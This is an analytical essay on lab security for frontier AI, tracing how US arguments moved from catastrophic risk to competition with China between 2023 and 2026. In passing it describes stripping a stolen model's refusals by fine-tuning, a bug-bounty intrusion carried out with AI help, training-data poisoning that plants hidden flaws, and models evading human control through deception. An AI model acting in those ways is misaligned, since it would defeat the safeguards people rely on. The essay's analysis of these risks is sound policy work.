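# From Catastrophic Risk to Competition with China: How the Case for Securing AI Labs Changed, 2023–2026

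## What lab security protects, and the two arguments for it

A frontier lab is a company that develops AI models at or near the most capable level of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Lab security means protecting what these companies make from thieves, spies and saboteurs. It includes data centre locks, network design, staff vetting and rules on who may open which files. Since 2023, researchers, companies and officials in the United States have proposed many plans for strengthening it, and they have defended those plans with two arguments. The catastrophic-risk argument is that a stolen or uncontrolled model could cause mass harm in anyone's hands. The competition argument is that theft or copying would hand America's lead to China. The case relied mostly on catastrophic risk in 2023, but by 2025 and 2026 it relied mostly on competition with China, at least in Washington. Both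 arguments depend on the same facts about what a lab owns and how someone could take it.

### What a thief can take

The asset that has drawn the most attention is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cites training costs of a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a finished model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Anyone who has the weights can avoid the training cost and pay only to run the model. They also need the architecture, the layout of the network before training, but that is a much smaller secret, and the structure of the weights may reveal it.

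A thief who steals a model's weights also escapes the developer's safeguards. Customers normally reach the model through the developer's servers, where the company can log requests, block some of them and close accounts. A thief can avoid these controls by running the file on other machines. The developer has trained the model itself to refuse certain requests, but Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in the podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that a thief can remove these refusals by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. The developer cannot recall or patch the stolen copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the thief does not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that restrain a company. Theft in effect turns a closed model into an open-weight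 model, one whose weights anyone can download, except that the thief decides who gets it.

Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods by which a lab trains its models, are harder to guard than weights. Weights can stay on a few servers, but methods are spread across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories, and some of the most valuable are simple enough to explain in a conversation at a party. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a later RAND study, reports that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Someone who steals weights gets a working model at once, while someone who steals a method can use it to build successive generations of better models, if they have the computers, data and engineers.

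The third thing a rival can take is a model's outputs. The rival, who may be a paying customer, sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This is called distillation, and it is unauthorised when it breaks the developer's terms. It copies the model's abilities without access to the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard from a non-profit task force, lists outputs among a lab's critical assets, along with models, research and software. It also lists inputs, since an attacker who poisons the training data could plant a hidden flaw.

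### Who might take it, and the five security levels

RAND's 2024 study sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which should stop the attackers of the matching class. Most later proposals use this scale.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
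| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access |
| SL4 | Routine operations of leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

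The levels are cumulative, and RAND's claims become more cautious towards the top. RAND describes an SL3 system as one that "can likely thwart" its attackers, but an SL5 system only as one that could plausibly be claimed to do so. The scale does not account for attackers' motive or nationality, so it ranks a Chinese intelligence service and a Russian one by the same measure.

Insiders share a level with criminal gangs because defending against either takes a similar investment. An insider threat is theft or sabotage by someone with legitimate access. In the 2024 interview, Nevo used an example to show why this worries security staff so much. Suppose a chief executive is 98% sure that each of the 50 employees who can read the weights won't steal them. If the employees act independently, the chance that none of them steals the weights is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%. The remedy is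 to let fewer people read the weights, regardless of how loyal the chief executive thinks they are.

Small outside teams have also become more capable than their size suggests. In late July 2026, three researchers at a company called Hacktron, looking for flaws in the hope of a reward, used Anthropic's models to get into the ChatGPT accounts of some OpenAI users, including employees. It took them less than three days. One of them told CBS News, in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, that he would have needed two to three months working alone without the models. They did not reach any weights. But RAND defined its classes of attacker by people, weeks and dollars, and if AI models do part of the work, an attacker with a given budget can do more than in 2024.

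It is uncertain where the labs fall on this scale. The Financial Times cited two people familiar with the matter who placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, according to a Reuters story carried by Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Reuters could not verify this. If it is right, both companies are exposed to the ordinary operations of a leading state agency. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no publicly confirmed case of weight theft as of December 2025, although RAND had already counted one leak of a leading model, arguably two, citing Meta and the French company Mistral. The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has occurred, because national security experts told RAND's researchers that the great majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

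Higher security levels are very expensive. The draft SL5 standard requires a network with no outside connection, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' benchmark for protecting methods at the top level includes travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. A company cannot do this for everything it owns, so someone has to say which models warrant it and why.

### The catastrophic-risk argument

Put as a chain, the argument runs like this.

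1. Some models have, or will soon have, a dangerous ability, such as giving real help to people who want to make a biological weapon.
2. While the developer runs the model, its safeguards prevent most of the misuse.
3. A thief who holds the weights can remove those safeguards, and nobody can take the file back.
4. Among all the people who might steal, buy or be given the file, some would use it to cause mass harm. It takes only one.
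5. So every theft of such a model is dangerous, whoever commits it, and the developer should raise its security as the model's dangerous abilities grow.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger protection. Google's safety framework uses such thresholds, as the excerpts in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) show. Google recommends SL2 for a model that gives a first degree of help towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, because defences against some of these weapons are hard to build and a leak could do great damage. It also recommends SL2 for harmful manipulation, because the harm comes more slowly and society can defend itself. It recommends SL4 for a model that can automate machine-learning research. This reasoning applies the catastrophic-risk argument, though SL2 is modest protection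 for a model that helps with weapons, since by RAND's definitions a criminal syndicate could get past it.

The misuse argument is strongest on how long stolen weights remain a concern. Rodriguez asked Nevo whether stolen weights lose their value once a better model comes out. Nevo answered that a better model matters for competition between countries, though a theft might still give the attacker years of advantage. He said it doesn't matter for misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after a better one comes out.

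The argument is weakest in what it infers from premise 3. A panel chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio found in the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) that open-weight models lag less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If someone will publish a model with the same dangerous ability within a year, guarding the original only delays the ability's spread. Defenders of the argument can reply that a delay is useful when it leaves time to prepare vaccines or repair software, and that nobody has to publish a model once its dangers are known. Premise 1 is also a difficulty, because a threshold is only as useful as the test for whether a model has crossed it, and in 2024 RAND called the assessment of large-scale risk from a model "a nascent field".

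### The competition argument

The competition argument has its own chain.

1. The country whose companies have the most capable models gains economic and military power from them, and China is the rival best placed to take that position from the United States.
2. The American lead consists of weights, methods and model behaviour, all of which cost far less to copy than to create.
3. The Chinese state has the means to steal them, and Chinese labs have the computers and engineers to use what it brings back.
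4. Each theft shortens the lead, and the United States cannot win back what the thief has learned.
5. So American labs, with the government's help, should protect whatever the lead rests on, against China above all, and most heavily where the lead is longest.

Premise 3 has good support. RAND cited a 2023 statement by the FBI director implying that China had more than 175,000 hackers. Nevo pointed to a Chinese regulation that requires researchers and organisations with a presence in the country to report software flaws to the government, which passes them to its offensive units. Premise 3 also explains why the argument focuses on a state with an AI industry. A gang can do little with a stolen training method, so the theft affects the lead mainly if the gang sells the method, a possibility that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention.

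*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's proposal for the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, calls for a national programme to protect "America's strategic AI assets" from theft, malicious modification and sabotage. Nevo had told interviewers in 2024 that misuse concerned him most. The two positions are consistent, because a person can hold both arguments and lead with either.

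The competition argument depends largely on how much a lead of some months is worth. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), an essay against giving up safety rules for speed, argues that a country might rationally sacrifice a lot for a year of superiority if it brought decisive benefits, but that this makes little sense if rivals have the same abilities a few months later. Better security is a smaller sacrifice than weaker rules, but its value also depends on whether a short lead brings decisive benefits. The best support for the competition argument comes from automated research. Thiergart and colleagues list protecting a lab close to fully automating AI research and development as a primary use of SL5, since its models could speed up their own improvement. A lead of nine months might then widen instead of closing, but that is a forecast, and much of the argument's force depends on it.

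### Five questions for any proposal

Authors seldom write out their premises. Five questions recover them, and the two arguments, in pure form, give different answers to each.

| Question | Catastrophic-risk argument | Competition argument |
|---|---|---|
| What harm do the authors fear? | Mass harm from misuse or loss of control | Loss of the American lead |
| From whom? | Anyone who gets the model, from amateurs to states | The Chinese state and Chinese labs |
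| To which asset? | First of all the weights of dangerous models | Weights, methods and outputs, wherever the lead rests on them |
| What do they ask for? | Security that rises with dangerous abilities | Security that rises with the size of the lead |
| Whom would it protect? | The public in every country | The United States and the companies that hold its lead |

Proposals often cover only some of these questions. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what the field should do. The item with the highest score for importance was a national deterrence strategy, meaning clear government policies to deter states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets. This specifies the attacker, the asset and the measure, but not what further harm the theft would lead to or who would be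 protected from it, so a supporter of either argument could vote for it.

Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI labs, and they disclose that some of their recommendations could expand its market. For that reason, RAND sent the paper to independent reviewers.

### Model A and Model B

A hypothetical case shows how the two arguments differ. Two American labs each have a new model, and the government can pay to raise security from SL2 to SL4 for only one of them. Model A is nine months ahead of anything in China but has no dangerous ability. Model B has a dangerous ability, but a Chinese lab already has an equally capable model that it has not published.

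An official who follows the competition argument would guard Model A, because Chinese labs would gain nine months by stealing it and almost nothing by stealing Model B. The official would worry about Model A's methods as much as its weights, because at the pace of progress that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report, nine months of better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by a little more than half. The official would also count distillation of Model A as a loss. Security matters most at the start, because a theft in the eighth month would lose only the one month of lead that remains.

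An official who follows the catastrophic-risk argument guards Model B, because its theft could give a terrorist group or a resentful employee the dangerous ability. The theft of Model A would hurt its owner but pose little danger to anyone else, since the thief would get only a capable, unpolished assistant. The official still guards Model B despite the Chinese copy, which gives the ability to only one more holder.

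However, the copy reduces how much the American lab's security can achieve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better security cuts the chance of theft from the American lab from 20% to 5%, and that a thief could also try the Chinese lab. If the Chinese lab has a 10% chance of losing its model, the chance that the ability escapes from at least one of the two falls from 28% to 14.5%. If the Chinese lab has a 50% chance, the figure falls only from 60% to 52.5%. The worse the Chinese lab's security, the less the American lab's spending on security achieves. This may be why Google, in recommending SL4 for automated research, insisted that it "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". The American official therefore has a reason to want the Chinese lab to be well guarded, a conclusion the competition argument cannot support.

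If a single model is both nine months ahead and dangerous, the two officials will want the same security. Theft by China would end the lead and give China the dangerous ability. Because the security levels are cumulative, a lab that can stop a leading state agency can also stop most gangs and amateurs, so the same measures work whether the official is worried about China or about everyone. The most capable models may well be both ahead and dangerous, so the stated reason for a proposal can change from one year to the next while the proposed measures stay the same. The officials agree only while the lead lasts. Once Chinese labs catch up, the official who wanted to protect the lead no longer has a reason to fund the security, but the official who was worried about the dangerous ability still does.

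## The reasons given from July 2023 to October 2024

Most people who have argued for securing AI labs have cited both catastrophic risk and competition with China. Between July 2023 and October 2024 the White House, Anthropic, RAND and a former OpenAI researcher all put their reasons in writing, and most of them gave several. The White House mentioned no rival country in its July 2023 text, but in its October 2024 text it gave the American lead as its reason for protecting AI from foreign spies. The change therefore began under Joe Biden, before Donald Trump won the November 2024 election and before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

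### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 Biden hosted seven AI companies at the White House (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and announced eight voluntary commitments from them. In the third, they promised to invest in safeguards against hackers and insiders to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights". The administration issued a fact sheet and a full text, and the reasons in them differ.

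The White House fact sheet *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) is about public safety. The administration wrote that it wanted to protect Americans "from harm and discrimination". It called weights "the most essential part of an AI system", and the companies agreed to release them only on purpose and after considering the security risks. The administration wanted an international framework for AI and had consulted 20 governments, not including China, about the commitments. The fact sheet does not mention China.

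The full text of the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (2023) gives a mostly commercial reason for guarding weights. The companies promised to treat them as "core intellectual property for their business", limit access to employees whose jobs required it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and store the weights in a suitably secure environment. The insider-threat programme had to match the protection each company already gave its most valuable trade secrets, so a company that protected those poorly could protect its weights just as poorly.

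An owner has this reason to protect its property whether or not a model is dangerous and whether or not a rival state wants it, so it is separate from both the catastrophic-risk argument and the competition argument. The dangers appear under the first commitment, on testing, where the companies agreed to test whether a model could help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hack, or copy itself. Only the introduction connects these dangers with the weights, where the administration wrote that companies should guard their models to "prevent misuse, reduce risks to society, and protect national security".

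The commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, and they left each company free to publish its weights. The commercial reason also explains this freedom, since an owner may give away what it owns. For someone worried about mass harm, it is a serious omission, because publishing a dangerous model gives it to everyone at once. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary by Ee and O'Brien for the Centre for the Governance of AI, noted this omission at the time. It pointed out that Meta had published some of its most advanced models while most of the other signatories were more reluctant, and that the seven had reached no consensus.

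They also recorded that American officials were already worried about China. Paul Nakasone, the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), and Nathaniel Fick, the ambassador for cyberspace, had warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models to get ahead. Anne Neuberger, a White House adviser, said the government had briefed the labs on cybersecurity. According to the White House fact sheet, the companies themselves asked for a meeting on cyber threats after their chief executives visited in May. Officials were therefore making the competition argument by the summer of 2023, but the administration did not use it to justify the commitments.

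### Anthropic's post, four days later

On 25 July, Anthropic, one of the seven companies, gave a reason that neither White House text contained. It wrote in *Frontier Model Security* (2023) that future models could "upend economic and national security affairs within and among nation-states". Because of "the strategic nature of this technology", it argued, labs had to protect their research and models against "theft or misuse" with security far beyond normal commercial practice.

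The word "strategic" could support either argument. An official worried about competition would fear a shift of power between states, but Anthropic did not say which state should have that power. It did not mention China or an American lead, and it described the attackers only as "highly resourced malicious cyber actors". The mention of misuse belongs to the catastrophic-risk argument. But by including research, Anthropic asked for protection of methods as well as weights, which went further than the White House commitment.

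Its main proposal was two-party control, under which nobody at the lab would have standing access to the systems used to build and run models. An employee who needed access would ask a colleague for it, give a business reason, and receive it for a limited time. Nevo illustrates the benefit with 50 employees, each 98% likely to be honest. The chance that at least one would steal the weights is about 64%, but the chance that at least two would is about 26%, and those two would still have to find each other. The control is weaker against a thief who tricks an honest colleague into approving a request.

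Anthropic also asked the government to use its buying power. A presidential order in 2021 had led to security rules for software sold to federal agencies, and the industry spent heavily to keep its contracts. Similar rules for AI companies and cloud providers would cover most frontier labs without a new law, since many labs run their models on those providers' machines. Anthropic also suggested treating AI labs as something like critical infrastructure, as the government does banks, so that labs and agencies could share information about attacks. It acknowledged that compulsory rules might follow. Anthropic was already putting the recommended controls in place, so such rules would have cost its slower competitors more.

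### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and Trump repealed it in January 2025. The order, which the Federal Register (2023) published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, covers subjects as far apart as tenant screening and veterans' health care. It also contains the clearest official statement of the catastrophic-risk argument from this period, in the definition of a "dual-use foundation model". This is a large model, trained on broad data, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order gives three examples of how:

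- it makes it much easier for non-experts to design, make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- it enables powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- it can evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation".

A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against these uses. This matters for theft because someone who stole the model could remove them.

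The order required companies developing such models to tell the government how they physically and digitally protected the weights and the training process, and to share the results of their safety tests. Until the government produced its own test standards, those results had to include any tests of whether a model helped "non-state actors" make biological weapons or could replicate itself. The order set no minimum level of security, so a company with poor security could comply by reporting it.

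The Commerce Department had no agreed test for dangerous abilities, so the order used computing power as a temporary substitute. The reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. The lower threshold for biological models shows that the drafters had biological dangers in mind. Owners of computing clusters capable of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second also had to report them. A cluster of that size would need at least about 12 days to train a model that reached the general threshold. But computing power indicates how advanced a model is as much as how dangerous it is, so the developers of both Model A and Model B in the earlier example would probably have had to report.

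Biden's 2023 executive order never names China. It mentions "our competitors" among the nations with which he wanted to promote safety and security principles. The order also called for rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. The stated reason was that "foreign malicious cyber actors" could use such models for attacks. Only in later years did officials defend limits on foreign access as a way of holding back China.

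The order covers theft for commercial advantage separately, under "Promoting Innovation". There Biden told the Department of Homeland Security to collect reports of AI-related intellectual property theft, investigate incidents that bore on national security and share the information with the FBI. The order therefore contains some elements of both arguments, but it protects weights because of what a model could do, treats intellectual property theft as a matter of ownership, and does not connect either with a race.

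Security staff at the labs described the threat in similarly broad terms. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Jason Clinton of Anthropic worried about opportunistic criminals, terrorist groups and states, and said that an attacker with the weights file would have "the entire neural network".

### RAND's two reports

RAND published an interim report on model weights in October 2023, the month of the executive order, and announced the final version in its 30 May 2024 newsletter, *One Way to Make AI More Secure*. The five security levels come from the final report, which also discusses motives more explicitly than any other source from this period.

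"There has always been a commercial motivation to secure AI models," RAND wrote. The new concern was that future models might become dangerous enough to matter for national security, which brought in "the security and interests of the broader public". National security here means protection from what the models could do. RAND gave misuse in cybersecurity and biotechnology as examples, and cited in support the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, a statement on AI risks that China also signed. The study came from RAND's Meselson Center, which works to reduce biological threats and the risks of new technologies. The interim report gave biological weapons as an example of the possible harm.

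The second motive gives people outside a lab a say in its security. If only the company's money is at stake, the company can decide how much protection to buy. RAND argued that once the public is also at risk, one security team's idiosyncratic judgement can have consequences far beyond the firm, and policymakers need to be able to question it. They need a shared vocabulary to do that, so RAND wrote its security levels for use both inside and outside the labs.

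The researchers interviewed 32 experts. Six were government information-security specialists, six were prominent specialists from the security industry, 14 were senior staff at frontier AI companies, four were independent experts who had worked at such companies, and two studied insider threats. The researchers used the interviews and published evidence to compile a list of ways to steal weights. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the company's page on the report, gives the total as 38 "meaningfully distinct" ways. Irregular was then called Pattern Labs, and its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report.

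RAND included a method of attack if it found evidence that someone had used it in an actual attack. Without such evidence, it included the method if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several testified to attacks that had never become public. The researchers then estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method, showed the experts provisional scores, invited corrections and held workshops to finalize the scores.

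This procedure is good at showing which attacks are possible but less good at measuring them. The scores are rough averages, most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and people who see a provisional score before giving their own may stay close to it. More than half of the interviewees had worked in frontier labs, which helps in understanding how labs operate, but only six came from the government's security agencies. RAND's conclusions about the most capable states therefore depend on fewer people than the total of 32 suggests.

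RAND also excluded models whose weights were not critical to secure from those worth protecting, and gave danger to public safety as one reason weights might be critical. It excluded published models too, since guarding one copy achieves nothing when anyone can download another. RAND cited China as an example of a capable attacker, but did not include the loss of an American lead among the motives it gave.

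### Chip controls and the motive to steal

In 2024, Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive and a co-author of the interim report, claimed that American controls on chip exports increase China's incentive to steal, a motive that RAND's levels leave out. The Biden administration used these controls to stop China from buying or making the specialised chips on which companies train large models, according to *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, by analysts at Georgetown University's CSET.

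Matheny's claim is economically plausible. The controls make it more expensive for a Chinese lab to train its own model but don't make it more expensive to steal one, so theft becomes relatively more attractive. A thief still needs chips to run the model, and many of them to serve millions of users, but training needs the largest concentration of advanced chips.

If chip export controls give the countries they target more reason to steal from AI labs, then poor lab security weakens the controls, and anyone who supports the controls has a reason to support lab security too. Only countries under the controls have this motive, so this argument applies to China specifically, unlike a worry about terrorists or criminals. The claim is hard to test because it concerns a motive. China was accused of stealing foreign technology long before the chip controls existed, and a rise in attempts after the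 controls could equally reflect the growing value of AI.

### Aschenbrenner's chapter

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published a series of essays, *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the intellectual work people do, within a few years, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, soon afterwards. His chapter on security opens with a blunt version of the competition argument, that American labs were handing the key secrets of AGI to the Chinese Communist Party "on a silver platter".

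Unlike RAND, Aschenbrenner worried more about the theft of methods than of weights, at least for the moment. He thought stealing GPT-4's weights would not help China much, but labs were then working out the methods that would lead to AGI, and thousands of people had access to the most important ones. He estimated that better methods made computing about three times (half an order of magnitude) more efficient each year, close to the 2.8 times that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later estimated. Over three or four years, Aschenbrenner's rate compounds to between 30 and 100 times, while he estimated that chip controls raised Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold. By these estimates, the United States was making large sacrifices to deny China one advantage while leaking a larger one.

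Aschenbrenner also made the catastrophic-risk argument in the chapter, in several forms. A terrorist or rogue state could steal a model and remove its safety layers. Weapons invented by a superintelligence could spread to dozens of states. Security would also be the first defence against an AI that its makers could not control, because they could build and test it on computers with no outside connection. In a footnote, he compared keeping AI from rogue states with keeping nuclear weapons from them, which the United States tries hard to do even though its own arsenal would still be far ahead. This reason for security would hold however long the American lead was.

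The original part of the chapter is how he joins the two arguments. He wrote that the lead over China is "the necessary buffer that gives us margin to get AI safety right".

1. Building superintelligence safely will take extra time, perhaps six months of research at the critical stage.
2. A country can afford those months only if its rival is well behind. With a lead of one or two years it can slow down, but with a lead of one or two months it will hurry.
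3. Theft could reduce a long lead to almost nothing. The worst case is theft of a model able to do AI research by itself, since the thief could use it to build better ones.
4. So protecting the lead from China also protects the world from an accident.

On this reasoning, someone who fears catastrophe should want to preserve the American lead, and the two officials in the earlier example would agree about Model A. Step 2 is the weak point, because a lead gives a country time, but somebody has to decide to use that time for safety, and American labs also race one another. Aschenbrenner himself complained that when labs faced hard choices about security, "startup attitudes and commercial interests prevail". If they behave the same way about safety, they may use a longer lead over China to build more powerful models sooner, with no more care. He would answer that the government will have taken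 charge by then. In that case the argument depends on a government project, and better security alone would not be enough.

He did want the government involved. He cited a security expert's estimate that China could probably steal the weights if it made them its top priority, even if the companies did everything they could on their own, and that only something like a government project could bring the chance below 10%. He called RAND's study the best public resource, and the measures he proposed resemble its highest security level: data centres without outside connections, guarded like military bases; researchers working in rooms built for classified material; security clearances and constant monitoring for staff; and NSA teams trying to break in. These measures would cover the computers that serve customers as well as those that train models.

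Some people objected that such security would slow American labs too much. Aschenbrenner thought this confused a lab's interest with the country's. A lab that accepts a 10% slowdown alone may lose to its competitors. If every lab accepts it, the United States progresses at 90% speed but keeps the resulting advantage, whereas without security its rivals can steal everything it discovers. This is a good argument for a rule that binds all labs, but it assumes that nearly everything would be stolen without the rule, and the evidence in the chapter does not show that.

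Aschenbrenner's strongest evidence was the case of Ding, a Google employee whom American prosecutors charged with stealing AI code. According to the indictment, Ding pasted the code into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to his own account. Aschenbrenner also pointed out that Google DeepMind rated its current security at the lowest level in its safety framework. His other evidence was a list of successful spying operations against other targets, gossip in San Francisco and the investor Marc Andreessen's belief that China had fully penetrated the labs, which Andreessen called "my own assumption". This evidence shows that a capable state could easily steal from the labs, but not that theft was happening daily. Aschenbrenner predicted that the labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026,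 and the prediction is hard to check because neither a thief nor a victim has much reason to announce that a method was stolen.

The chapter opens with an episode from the history of the atomic bomb and returns to it near the end. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish a measurement showing that graphite could help sustain a nuclear reaction. A German physicist then measured graphite wrongly, and with no American figure to correct him, the German project chose heavy water, which proved a dead end. Secrecy helped because the rival had made a mistake that one published number would have exposed. Chinese labs can find such mistakes without published results by testing methods on their own models, though more slowly.

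Like Aschenbrenner, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, turned to the rivalry with China that summer, basing his argument on it in a July newspaper article.

### The National Security Memorandum of October 2024

Biden's 2023 order had told his staff to prepare a second document, on AI and national security. He signed it on 24 October 2024 as the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Shortly before, in the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power of AI for U.S. National Security* (2024), officials told reporters that the president had commissioned the memorandum to "maintain our edge over rivals" while building effective safeguards. The 2023 order had asked for guidance on how the military and intelligence agencies should use AI, and for action on adversaries' use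 of it against the United States, without this emphasis on an edge over rivals.

In the memorandum, Biden wrote that other countries were almost certainly trying to obtain American advances in AI for their own national security. He listed their methods as research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and advanced cyber espionage, and made it government policy to protect American AI from them "to maintain a lead in foundational capabilities". Competition was therefore the official reason for protecting AI developers three months before Biden left office.

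The memorandum also introduces a term for what needs protecting, "critical technical artifacts". These are information that would make it much cheaper for anyone but the developer to recreate, obtain or use a model's abilities. They include a trained model's weights and sometimes its training data and code. The 2023 dual-use definition depended on the harm a model could do, whereas this one depends on how much the information would lower a copier's costs. Model A, which is nine months ahead and harmless, would not be a dual-use foundation model, but its weights would be critical technical artifacts. Read literally, the term might also cover a large collection of a model's answers, which a rival could use for distillation, though the memorandum does not give that example.

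The 2023 order put the duty to report on the security of model weights in a section on safe and reliable AI, next to tests for help with biological weapons. The 2024 memorandum put the weights under protection from foreign intelligence and moved the tests for dangerous abilities to a separate section. In that section, Biden asked the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, to test at least two frontier models within 180 days for help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons, and for harmful behaviour of their own. The Institute's testing depended on the companies' cooperation. Biden gave the NSA and the Department of Energy similar work on cyber and nuclear dangers. The concern about catastrophe was as detailed as before, but it now justified testing, and the reason for protecting the weights from theft was concern about the US lead in AI.

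The safety and competition arguments remained partly connected. In the memorandum, Biden made a milder version of Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead serves safety, saying that American technological leadership would let like-minded countries work together against misuse and accidents. The definition of dual-use models and the reporting duty in the 2023 order also remained in force.

The memorandum gave agencies, not labs, the work of countering theft. It offered labs help where necessary but set no security standard for them. The National Security Council and the Director of National Intelligence had 90 days to review whether spying on American AI ranked high enough among the country's intelligence priorities. Intelligence officials and several departments had 180 days to list the most likely ways foreigners could disrupt or compromise the AI supply chain. The committee that reviews foreign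 investment would consider whether a deal gave foreigners access to training techniques, algorithmic improvements or critical technical artifacts. Biden also made it a national security priority to attract skilled foreigners, subject to vetting, to American AI, because much of the industry's lead came from immigrants. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, wrote about AI staff mainly as people to vet, monitor and discourage from leaving.

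The memorandum has a classified annex on how adversaries use AI, but its public text does not name China. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, named China when he launched the memorandum at the National Defense University. According to ASIS International's *How the Biden Administration Memo Affects Private Sector*, he said the United States had to keep investing to stay ahead, especially of the People's Republic of China, and warned, "Our lead is not guaranteed." The Jakarta Post's *US unveils national security plan to step up use of AI* (2024) described the memorandum as the first strategy of its kind to counter threats from rivals such as China.

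Some of the difference from 2023 comes from the kind of document the memorandum was. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), Sullivan thanked the intelligence agencies, the Defense Department and the National Security Council staff for producing it. Their jobs involve thinking about rivals, and they wrote it largely for one another, whereas the 2023 commitments were promises by companies to the public. An earlier memorandum by the same offices on the same subject would be a fairer comparison, but Sullivan called this one the country's first such strategy. The reasons did change, but the texts alone cannot show how much of the change came from officials changing their minds and how much from different officials doing the writing.

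### What was new by the end of October 2024

| Text | Harm it puts first | Attackers | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Loss of company property, harm to the public | Hackers and insiders | Not named |
| Anthropic, July 2023 | Theft or misuse of a strategic technology | Well-resourced hackers | Not named |
| Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register), October 2023 | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | "Sophisticated threats" | Not named |
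| RAND, May 2024 | Loss of company property, danger to the public | Amateurs to leading states | Named as a capable state |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Loss of the American lead | The Chinese state, then others | Named throughout |
| White House memorandum, October 2024 | Loss of the American lead | Foreign states | Not named in public |

Between July 2023 and October 2024, the government's purpose in securing AI models changed. In 2023, the White House justified its commitments on grounds of public safety, and rival states were among those who might steal a dangerous model. By October 2024, the government was protecting models and training methods so that the United States would stay ahead of those states. Counting mentions of China would misdate this change, because officials had already warned about Chinese theft by the summer of 2023, and the presidential text that most clearly defends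 the US lead does not name China.

Distillation, which copies a model by training another on its answers, had hardly entered the discussion. RAND included "mimicry" of weights in its scope, but neither the White House nor Aschenbrenner treated distillation as a threat in these texts. The government also had not required any lab to reach a particular level of security, either to prevent catastrophe or to compete with China.

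Two of the explanations for the later change, Trump's administration and DeepSeek's R1, may account for the competition argument becoming much more prominent or the catastrophic-risk argument being pushed aside. But neither can explain how the competition argument entered federal policy, because it was already in a policy Biden signed in October 2024.

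## What changed with the Trump administration

Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025. By the end of July his administration had repealed Biden's AI order, adopted American "dominance" as its goal, removed the word "safety" from the AI Safety Institute's name and published a plan for winning an AI race. The change of government is the simplest explanation for the change in reasons, but it doesn't explain the competition argument, which was already in Biden's 2024 memorandum. It might explain why the catastrophic-risk argument lost its place, or why the measures changed. The best evidence is what officials wrote about protecting labs, which was very little.

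### The January orders

*Executive Order 14148* (2025), which Trump signed on his first day in office, revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including Executive Order 14110. This removed the basis for requiring developers to tell the government how they protected the weights of dangerous models. Trump justified all the revocations together, citing diversity programmes, open borders and climate policy, and offered no argument against the reporting requirement.

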